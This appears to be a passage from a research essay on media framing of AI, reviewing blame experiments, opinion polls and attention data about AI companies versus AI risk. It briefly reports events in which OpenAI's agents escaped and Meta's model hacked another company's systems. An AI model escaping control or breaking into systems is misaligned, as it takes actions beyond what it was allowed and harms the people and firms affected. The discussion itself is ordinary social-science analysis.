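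Other researchers have repeated the restaurant experiments. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, got the same results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the effect on blame was smaller and there was no effect on financial liability. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found the effect again among American undergraduates. The effect is therefore probably real in English, but it may not be equally strong in every language in which people read about AI.

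Cause and effect are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Fausey and Boroditsky found that in trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, 77 per cent of cases ended in a guilty verdict when the record contained "burned it", against 57 per cent when it contained "it burned". The wording may have swayed the jury, or witnesses may have said "burned it" because the defendant had clearly done so. Consistent with the second explanation, *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who thought an act was intentional were more likely to describe it with a person as the subject. Likewise, a reporter who writes "Block cut 4,000 jobs" may already have concluded that AI had little to do with it.

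"AI cost her job" is a different kind of sentence from "the napkin ignited", though. It has a culprit, and the culprit is software.

### When software discriminates

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to people and software that discriminated in the same way in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). In their main experiment, participants read about an invented firm, AeonTech, that hired almost no women for engineering jobs because the screener of its applications gave women lower ratings. Half the participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and the other half read that it was an algorithm.

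Outrage was 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and that belief accounted statistically for the whole difference. The team's first sample of 240 showed no significant difference, so they recruited about 560 more people, which made a false positive more likely. But they found the same gap in five other experiments, one with 1,503 people in Britain, so this one is probably not a fluke.

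The gap disappeared when the researchers asked about outrage at AeonTech itself rather than at the act. Participants disliked the company more from the start if it let an algorithm screen people (24 versus 11). After they learned about the discrimination, their outrage rose by 41 points if an algorithm was responsible and by 49 if a person was. The final scores, 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the person, were too close to show a clear difference.

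Other questions did produce a gap. When people judged two firms side by side, they were about 5 points less negative about the one whose algorithm had discriminated. In an experiment, 225 men rated a company's legal liability at 49 when an algorithm was responsible and 67 when a person was. This was the largest gap, but the question was about intentional discrimination. A careful juror might well decide that software has no intentions, so some of the gap may reflect sound legal reasoning.

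The experiment most relevant to the critics included the developer. Participants imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon, and some also learned about Beyond Computers, the firm that made the hiring software.

| Who discriminated | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| Software from a firm that underpays women and treats them badly | 5.83 |
| Software, with nothing about who made it | 5.52 |
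| Software from a firm that women run and that pays everyone equally | 4.96 |

Two or three sentences about how the developer behaved were enough to make people as angry at the software as they were at a person. This supports the idea that reporting on conduct changes how readers judge a product. The admirable developer also gained more than the bad one lost, though the software did the same harm, so a company that spends heavily on seeming responsible could benefit. Bigman and colleagues add that people may have been reacting to the firm rather than to anything they believed about its software.

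Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a person and their outrage at software.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, contradicts the finding that people excuse algorithms. It reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Yochanan Bigman also worked on the earlier project, so rivalry between laboratories can't explain the contradiction. People's expectations of algorithms may have been changing as they read more news about biased software. If so, the older finding may not hold in 2026.

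### Mistakes that stick to a company and mistakes that spread

Marketing researchers Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) proposed in *When Algorithms Fail* that people see less of a mind in an algorithm than in a person, so they hold it less responsible for its errors and judge the company less harshly. In one experiment, people thought better of an investment firm that had lost its customers' money if a program had made the mistake than if a manager had. When nobody had made a mistake, their opinion of the firm didn't depend on whether it relied on programs or managers.

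The result was the same when participants were deciding what to do with real money. They could donate some of their pay to the World Health Organization through an invented electronics company whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

| Experiment | What people judged | Software at fault | Person at fault |
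|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | 65 | 60, not significantly different |
| Bigman and colleagues | Blame and anger, two firms side by side (0 to 100) | 54 | 60 |
| Bigman and colleagues | Liability for intentional discrimination (0 to 100) | 49 | 67 |
| Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi | Opinion of the investment firm (higher is better) | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi | Cents donated through the company | 21 | 8 |

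In four of the five rows, the company does better if software was at fault, so an executive has a reason to blame the algorithm, whether or not that is the most useful account of what went wrong. In *Sorry, Siri*, a McCombs School of Business article about the research, Srinivasan advises managers that companies that use technology to supervise their algorithms should highlight it, and that those that use people may be wiser to keep quiet.

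Chatbots may not get the same leniency. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people were less forgiving when the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, or did a task that was interactive or a matter of taste, all of which apply to ChatGPT. When Bigman and colleagues described their hiring algorithm as if it were human, people thought it more prejudiced but were no angrier. None of these experiments involved a chatbot that talked a child into something dangerous, and people's reactions to software that sorts job applications may not predict how they would react to that.

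*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested how a failure by an algorithm or a person affects people's trust in others doing the same job. Its 13 experiments had 3,724 participants and were mostly about government services. In one, people read a true story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get it wrong. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.3 among those who had read about an algorithm and 4.8 among those who had read about a person.

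People generalise more from a failed algorithm because they think algorithms are much alike. The effect went away when the researchers pointed out that the systems differ, and also when a person had the final say. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar effect with good news, as their text about energy-saving buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

In another experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues added a version in which a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Readers thought another algorithm was quite likely to repeat an algorithm's mistake (5.1). They thought it less likely that another person would repeat a person's mistake (4.5) or that another brand would repeat a brand's (4.2). They also assumed that people had made the brand's decisions, so naming a company seems to make readers think of the people involved, whom the phrase "the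 algorithm" leaves out.

Together these findings give the critics a better argument than the distraction hypothesis does. If a headline names AI as the wrongdoer, readers may blame the company a little less and become more suspicious of all AI, including systems from uninvolved firms. But naming the company also has a drawback. Readers who blame one company are less likely to expect the same behavior from others, so a run of stories about OpenAI's misconduct might leave them unconcerned about Google. Critics who mainly object to the concentration of power across the industry would not want that.

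### Messages designed to mobilise people

Campaigners test messages too, usually to find out what will make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public does not care much about an issue, elites and institutions decide it, so without mass pressure the technology lobby will usually get its way. In the paper's message tests, risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people, and extinction had the least.

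The next year, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about people's lives made AI much more salient, which counts against that advice. It doesn't refute the paper, because the story was also somewhat concrete, since Coxon accused two named companies. But it suggests that a catastrophe message does better when someone in particular is responsible for the danger. A test that offers people "extinction" or "jobs" as separate themes would not detect this.

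The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, comes closest to the critics' view. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, its chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), writes that the public sees AI as either utopian progress or unavoidable apocalypse, and that both views make its course seem inevitable, which makes regulation seem pointless. Kendall-Taylor also objects to politicians who talked about OpenAI's escaped agents as if they were characters in a *Terminator* film, because this leads people to think about catching and punishing the agents rather than examining the company that built them.

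The institute recommends a three-step message saying that actual people make these products, that those people and their data have biases that need countering, and that policymakers can hold them in check. Kendall-Taylor says the institute's research since 2022 has found messages that shift thinking across party lines, but gives no figures and does not say who paid for the work. The article openly aims to increase demand for regulation, and it appeared in a publication that campaigns against the Trump administration.

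The experiments on blame support some of this. Bigman and colleagues showed that information about a developer can make people angrier about what its software does. But the same experiment gives reason for caution about the institute's first step, because reminding people that humans made the software calmed them down if those humans sounded nice. The objection to humanising AI has less support, since Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people judged a brand more harshly when its algorithm seemed human. Talk of rogue agents might still change which remedies people think of, rather than how much blame they assign, but that needs its own test.

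### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave some people a story about whether AI is good or bad and others a story about a company's conduct, then asked both groups about the companies. This would not be difficult to arrange. A researcher could write four articles about a single event, such as Meta's disclosure in August 2026 that its model had hacked another company.

| | Unfavourable | Favourable |
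|---|---|---|
| About the technology | AI models can break into real companies' systems | The same skill can help defenders find their weak points first |
| About the company | A contractor's mistake during testing put Meta's model online | Meta told the public what had gone wrong |

Using both favourable and unfavourable versions, the researcher could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the tone. A fifth group would read a booster and a doomer arguing about the event, because the critics object to that kind of coverage. A sixth would read about something unrelated, such as gardening.

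Everyone would then rate their concern about each item on a list separately. An article about Meta's mistake is bound to make people worry about Meta, so the list should include companies and problems that none of the articles mentioned, such as whether Google treats its contractors fairly or whether a few firms have too much power. It should also include extinction and job losses, to see whether stories about companies distract people from those risks.

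An experiment could compare people who read about the "AI good or AI bad" debate with people who read about gardening and people who read about Meta's conduct. If those who read about the debate ended up less concerned about AI companies than the gardening group, the debate would be a distraction, and editors would have a reason to publish less of it. If they were less concerned only than the Meta group, the debate would do harm only when it displaced reporting on companies. Editors could then publish more of that reporting without cutting coverage of the debate.

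The experiment would have to be large, because the effects are likely to be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold, a researcher needs about this many people in each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Fausey and Boroditsky found an effect on blame of about half a standard deviation, which can be detected with 63 people per group. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 per group, or some 9,400 for all six groups, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total. The researcher should also say beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter, because otherwise each side could interpret a null result however it liked.

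For a little more money, the same people could test Marx's argument about AI directly. They would judge a bank after reading either that AI rejected an applicant or that the bank used AI to reject the applicant. Bigman and colleagues changed who did the screening, and Fausey and Boroditsky changed how accidents caused by people were described, so neither team tested on its own the wording that critics of AI coverage complain about.

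Reading a single article can't reproduce the effect of months of news, so the researcher could send participants a weekly newsletter for two months, with a different mix of stories for each group, and question them again some time after it ended. Measuring the effect on the public agenda would require newsrooms to cooperate, which is harder to arrange but has been done. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times, and reported in 2017 that people then posted more about those subjects on social media. If outlets did the same with AI, covering company conduct in some weeks and the debate over whether AI is good or bad in others, researchers could see whether people talked less about the companies in the weeks when outlets covered the debate.

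## Surveys of opinion about AI and about the companies

Opinion polls record the views people already hold, whereas experiments measure how people react in the minutes after reading something. In a few polls, the same people answered questions about both AI and the companies behind it. If worry about AI displaced worry about the companies, the people most alarmed by AI should be fairly relaxed about the companies.

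Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,270 American adults, run with Bentley University in May 2026. In the poll, 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025, and 9 per cent thought it did more good than harm. Twenty-seven per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent.

Fifty-two per cent of respondents said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, so the public is much less polarised than the debate between boosters and doomers. We can't tell how many of those people had weighed the evidence and how many had no strong opinion.

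Both views worsened over the year, most of all among adults under 30. In that group the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent, and the share with some trust in businesses fell from 30 to 20 per cent. This is the opposite of what displacement predicts. The share who see more harm is back to its 2023 level, but trust in businesses is still somewhat higher than it was then.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults, shows a pattern closer to displacement. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 per cent were very concerned that AI systems might act in ways humans could no longer control, and 39 per cent thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves. Among people under 30, the figures were 34 and 53 per cent. The older group was therefore more worried about losing control and less suspicious of the companies, but it was also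 much more likely to be unsure about the companies' motives. Among those who gave an opinion on motives, 64 per cent of the older group and 71 per cent of the younger group were suspicious, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whom people mean by "businesses"

Gallup's question about businesses covers firms that use AI as well as firms that make it. Someone who distrusts businesses may be thinking of an employer like Block, an insurer that lets software refuse claims, or OpenAI. The 27 per cent is therefore a poor measure of opinion about the companies that critics of AI coverage have in mind.

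Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, came slightly closer by asking how much confidence people had in American companies "to develop and use" AI responsibly. That wording includes AI developers but doesn't separate them from companies that only use AI. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence, the same as in August 2024.

Answers to Pew's main question about the technology hardly changed either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans in June were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year before. Opinions of AI and of the companies both fell in Gallup's polls and both stayed roughly the same in Pew's, so they do seem to move together. The one large change in Pew's February survey was in the share with little or no confidence in the government's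 ability to regulate AI, which rose from 62 to 67 per cent.

### ChatGPT is more popular than OpenAI

People can think better of a product than of the company that makes it. In February 2026, Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) asked 1,741 voters about OpenAI and ChatGPT. Fifteen per cent viewed OpenAI favourably and 46 per cent unfavourably, a net score of −31, while ChatGPT's net score was −11. Google, which also makes AI, scored +13, presumably because most people know it for other things.

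These people were also asked to describe AI in their own words, and some complained about companies without being prompted. They felt that AI was being forced on them, and one young man named Google, which puts AI answers into its search results. This complaint is about a company's choices, because a company could have avoided it by letting users turn the feature off.

In March and April, Morning Consult found that 32 per cent of American adults trusted OpenAI to do the right thing and 23 per cent did not (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The net score of +9 is forty points higher than Change Research's. Morning Consult asked about trust and Change Research about liking, and Change Research surveyed only voters, so neither number is a reliable measure of the public's opinion of OpenAI. The 20-point gap between OpenAI and ChatGPT is more dependable, because the same people answered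 the same question about both.

Poll results also depend on who takes part. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared only polls that recruited people at random, because anyone can sign up for the others. As a warning, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a random sample, 3 per cent did. Pew and Gallup recruit at random, but they mostly ask about AI or about companies in general. Most questions about particular AI companies come from firms such as Morning Consult, YouGov and Harris, which rely largely on volunteers.

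Verasight, which recruits by several methods, asked about whole industries, which gives AI companies something to be compared with.

| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Drug makers | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

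Americans rate AI companies about as badly as oil companies, which reporters have been investigating for more than a century. Even if journalists have neglected the conduct of AI companies, the public has not concluded that the companies are harmless. The 37 per cent is close to the 39 per cent who told Gallup a month earlier that AI itself does more harm than good. But the share who saw more good than harm was three times as large for the companies as for the technology. This may be partly because Verasight offered five answers, including "somewhat more good than harm", and Gallup offered three.

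### Brands that move apart

Morning Consult found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust between April 2025 and April 2026. Musk's xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained 6 and Anthropic gained 1.4. General distrust of AI also grew, with the share of people who did not trust it at all rising from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026. That probably lowered trust in most of the brands, but people still came to trust some of them more.

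The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' opinions also varies by company. Axios and Harris publish a yearly ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In 2024 Republicans scored OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did, and in 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. OpenAI ranked 68th overall and Anthropic 15th.

The ranking makes Anthropic look like one of the most admired companies in America, yet 63 per cent of the voters in Change Research's February poll had never heard of it. Both results can be right, because people rate only companies they say they are familiar with (The Harris Poll, 2026), so Anthropic's high rank reflects the opinion of the minority who knew it. About 325 people rated each company, perhaps a little over a hundred from each party. In a sample of that size, a measured gap of 12 points is probably real, but a measured gap of 1 point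 could easily be a true gap of 4 or 5.

Public recognition of the companies varies widely. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey in which Caltech researchers gave 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which they had heard of. At least 92 per cent knew each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, while 74 per cent knew OpenAI, 47 per cent Anthropic and 15 per cent xAI. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to know Moros, an invented company on the list, so random ticking was rare.

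Even people who know a company's name may know nothing about its conduct. Trust in Gemini rose in the same year as the layoffs at Google's contractor GlobalLogic. The people who trusted Gemini probably hadn't heard of GlobalLogic, though some may have read about the layoffs and not minded. They use Gemini, it works, and they have relied on Google for years. Brand trust mostly reflects experience of a company's products, so it is a poor measure of what people think of the company's conduct.

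The same goes for executives. By October 2026, despite weeks of headlines about Amodei's warnings and a long argument about whether he means what he says, 83 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with him, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Altman was unfamiliar to 65 per cent. Those who knew the two men mostly disliked them.

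### How a question builds in the frame

Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 survey of Americans on the same subject offered no middle answer.

| Poll | More harm | Equal | More good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 4–11 May 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | 55% | not offered | 34% |

In Quinnipiac's result, the country looks split into two camps, with pessimists ahead by about three to two. In Gallup's, it looks doubtful, with hardly any enthusiasts, and pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one. If the two samples held the same opinions, removing the middle answer added 16 points to the harm share and 25 points to the good share. Quinnipiac's question thus makes the public look more divided and less gloomy than Gallup's does.

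Both questions are worded as if "AI" itself does the harm or good, and the possible answers cover only the balance between the two. A person who finds ChatGPT useful but thinks OpenAI has too much power can't say so. Respondents may not be judging the same thing either. When Pew asked in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

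Roser's title is slightly too confident, because not every way of asking gives a negative result. In May, Morning Consult asked, "In general, do you feel positively or negatively about AI?" It found 37 per cent on each side and 26 per cent in between. Roser had reason to exclude the poll, since it relies on volunteers, but its question also differs from Pew's. Pew's options, "excited" and "concerned", differ in strength. It's easy to be mildly concerned, whereas "excited" suggests enthusiasm, and someone who simply finds AI handy might not pick it.

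The question format affects answers about extinction even more. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. In May, Morning Consult gave people a list of 16 criticisms of AI companies, and only 20 per cent agreed that there was a real risk of their products ending human civilisation. The September alarm accounts for some of the difference. But it is very easy to be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and people who say they are concerned when a pollster raises a danger may not pick it from a list.

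### Power, motives and control

Polls about the companies have the same weakness, because the share of Americans who object to corporate power depends on what the pollster asks them.

| Poll and date | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | How much "power and influence in politics today" social media companies have | 69% said too much |
| Navigator, July 2026, closely contested districts | Whether AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products and manipulates politics | 65% agreed |
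| Navigator, April 2026 | Up to three industries with too much influence over US politics | 34% chose tech and AI companies |
| Morning Consult, 6 May 2026 | Which criticisms of US AI companies they agreed with | 30% agreed that "They have too much influence" |

The first row comes from St. Aubin (2026), *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, and concerns social media companies, some of which also make AI. The Navigator rows come from *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) by Navigator Research, which works with Democratic pollsters. Navigator's "corrupt elite" statement combines addictive products, political manipulation and profits at everyone else's expense, so people could not agree with one part without accepting the rest. The alternative was a more positive statement, which 22 per cent chose. In the April poll people could pick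 only three industries, and even the most popular choice, oil and gas, got only 40 per cent. The lower figures probably better indicate how many people think of AI companies' power unprompted, and the higher ones how many agree when somebody suggests it.

Verasight told people that AI companies had proposed rules for their own industry and asked which view of the companies' motives was closest to theirs. The largest group, 43 per cent, thought the proposals were "primarily designed to benefit the companies", by favouring established players and blocking competition. Only 9 per cent thought the companies were primarily trying to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent weren't sure. The critics' theory of regulatory capture was therefore far more popular than Alexander's defence. But the poll gave people the explanation of how the rules would benefit the companies,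 and it took place four months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, so respondents can't have been judging that bill.

In a Morning Consult survey, only 12 per cent agreed that AI companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, asks about the leaders of "major AI companies" without naming any. Since so few people can identify Altman or Amodei, many people answering such a question must be thinking of Musk or Zuckerberg, or of rich executives in general.

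More people would give control of AI to the government than to AI companies, although more people also distrust the government. Verasight asked who should have the final say when the two disagree about safety, and 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent the companies, and 35 per cent weren't sure. Yet in Pew's February survey, more people lacked confidence in the government (67 per cent) than in the companies (59 per cent). Morning Consult also found that people trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, with net scores of −14 for the companies and −28 for the government. These answers are compatible, because a person can doubt that officials understand AI and still think a company shouldn't judge its own product.

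Support for the government was weaker when the question involved a specific company. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether one of Anthropic's models was safe, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The other 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation.

Most people will also give an opinion on a policy they have only just heard of when a pollster asks for one. Verasight described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies hand half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It named Sanders to half the sample and told the other half only that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 64 per cent with the name and 69 per cent without, a difference that may be due to chance. It is more surprising that about two-thirds of Americans backed such a drastic measure, though the four possible answers did not include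 "not sure". With the same choices, 89 per cent supported making independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before release.

Recent polls seldom ask about liability. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for strict rules, about three-quarters of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create. A better question would be whether people would still want companies to be liable if that could mean higher prices or fewer products.

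### Outside the United States

Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, always with the same question.

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80 |
| India | 73 |
| Brazil | 56 |
| South Korea | 47 |
| Germany | 22 |
| United States | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
| Canada | 3 |

OpenAI's dismissals, contracts and promises are the same in Lagos as in Toronto, so its conduct can't explain a 77-point gap. Differences in news coverage might explain it, but so might optimism about economic growth or satisfaction with a free tutor or translator. Some of the gap also comes from the survey method, because online panels in poorer countries mainly reach young, urban people with internet access. Over the year, trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Morning Consult gave a trend and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

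Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found much the same divide, with people in emerging economies reporting more trust in AI and more benefits from it than people in rich countries. People in emerging economies still want rules for AI, and majorities in almost every country supported every form of regulation the researchers asked about.

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products that use AI make them nervous and whether such products excite them. These are good-or-bad questions, although people can say yes to both. Ipsos also asks whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows. That question is about conduct, but again it covers companies that use AI, not specifically those that make it. In 2025, 59 per cent of respondents worldwide thought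 the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Ipsos' *AI Monitor* calls the United States an outlier for combining low trust with high nervousness, so the American polls that fill this debate are a poor guide to opinion worldwide.

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrusted AI and trusted the executives promoting it even less.

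### Why opinion changes

In September 2026, as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown filled the news, Navigator found that 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. By the first days of October, 46 per cent viewed it favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably. The net score rose in a month from −9 to +1 overall, and from −1 to +15 among Republicans. Navigator pointed out that President Trump had held a summit with technology leaders between the two surveys, but 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

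The recovery may be real, since alarm does fade, but it is smaller than it looks. A net score moves two points for every one percent of people who switch sides, and in a poll of about a thousand people, the usual size, chance alone could move it by around eight points. Pew's survey of 5,273 adults two weeks later was more negative. Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast, and that young adults were driving a rise in worry about its effects on schools and the environment.

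Comparing figures from different pollsters would have hidden that change. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent thought so, almost the same as the 63 per cent Pew found in February.

Pollsters offer several explanations for the longer-run decline. Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025, just before a wave of stories about layoffs, chatbots and mental health, and deepfakes. Axios points to executives' predictions of job losses, and to a change of president that made Republicans warmer towards the industry. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year, which could reflect the news or their own search for work. These changes all happened at about the same time, so the decline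 is consistent with all of these explanations.

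## How attention has moved between the technology and the companies

Pollsters learn what people think about AI by asking them. To find out how much attention AI got in a given month, and whether the companies got attention too, researchers use records made for other purposes, such as news articles, internet searches, bills, lawsuits and votes.

These records reflect the attention of different people and change at different speeds. Article counts show what editors chose to publish, search volume shows what the public was curious about, and both can double in a day. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so a researcher can easily see interest in one topic rise and fall but needs extra work to compare two topics. A bill takes weeks or months to write, and a politician can introduce one without expecting it to pass. Lawsuits are a poor guide to public interest because a single plaintiff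 can start one, but the complaint has to name a defendant and state what the defendant did. Officials set voting dates long in advance, so a vote may come when alarm is at its height or miss it.

### How public interest fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) gave the best-known account of how attention to a public problem rises and falls, the five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, hardly anyone except specialists knows about the problem. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix things. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the harm. Their interest then declines. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals, although the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

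Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the majority or a powerful minority benefited from its cause, and if it wasn't exciting in itself. The pay of Kenyans who label data meets all three conditions. Extinction fails the first and third because it would harm everyone and is exciting, though nobody has suffered from it yet, which may make it easy to forget. Downs expected pollution to fade more slowly than most issues, partly because people could blame it on a few rich and powerful villains. By the same reasoning, alarm about AI should last longer if people have companies to blame.

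*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood and Peters, 1985) tested the idea by tracking changes in the organisation of the American federal government, such as the creation of new agencies. These changes came in cycles, at different times in different policy areas, and peaked during or just after the height of public concern. We should therefore expect a burst of AI bills soon after an alarm, even if the public is about to lose interest.

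### The warnings of 2023

The main warnings of 2023 came within ten weeks, from the pause letter on 22 March to the extinction statement on 30 May. Critics said the warnings drew attention and money away from present harms, and others replied that there was room for both concerns. For months, hardly anyone on either side looked for evidence.

Late that year somebody did, in an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about extinction. It drew on new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, charitable grants and a comparison with environmental campaigns. The search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics, including present harms, well-known critics of AI companies and the organisations they work for. In effect, the analyst assumed that interest in each topic worked like this:

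Y = bX + cA + u

Y is interest in the topic, X is interest in extinction risk, A is interest in AI generally, and u is everything else. If b is negative, interest in extinction risk reduces interest in the topic, as the critics said. For six of the topics, the table gives b and the change in interest from the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings to the months after the warnings, both in standard deviations.

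| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction (b) | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |

For 10 of the 14 topics, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was clearly positive for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and clearly negative for copyright and AI ethics. Interest in 11 topics rose after the warnings.

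Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The analyst found one sign that extinction risk was crowding out these concerns. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that month, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. But a summit might concentrate on global dangers anyway, because governments can deal with biased software at home.

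The analyst concluded that the warnings had probably not reduced attention or funding for present harms, but admitted that each strand of evidence was weak. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 funding may reflect their views from before the warnings. The equation gives the right answer only if nothing in u also affects X. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and a striking new product could make people search for extinction and copyright at the same time, an effect that general interest in AI doesn't fully capture.

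The positive result for Bender probably arose because Bender had co-written a critical reply to the pause letter, so people who read about the letter also read about Bender. The warnings did bring attention to a critic of the companies, but that attention may have gone mainly to the quarrel, and the search data can't show whether anyone went on to read about data workers.

Most of the topics have little to do with how companies behave. Copyright comes closest, since the dispute is over whether firms such as OpenAI may train models on other people's work. It has the most negative estimate in the analysis, but interest in it also rose more than in any other topic, in a year when writers and artists were suing AI companies. If talk of extinction did displace some attention to copyright, other events more than offset the loss.

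The analyst disclosed in the post that they worked in AI governance and were closer to the people who worry about extinction. They concluded that the argument about distraction was unimportant because the two camps really disagree about how large the risks are. That is probably right about the camps, but an editor with one free reporter still has to choose what to cover.

### A resignation in September 2026

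The second wave began when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X, around 8 September 2026 (accounts differ by a day either way). By 10 September the post had 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. A view on X can mean somebody scrolled past, so these figures are better for comparing posts than for counting readers.

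Coxon's post was about the companies as much as the technology. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

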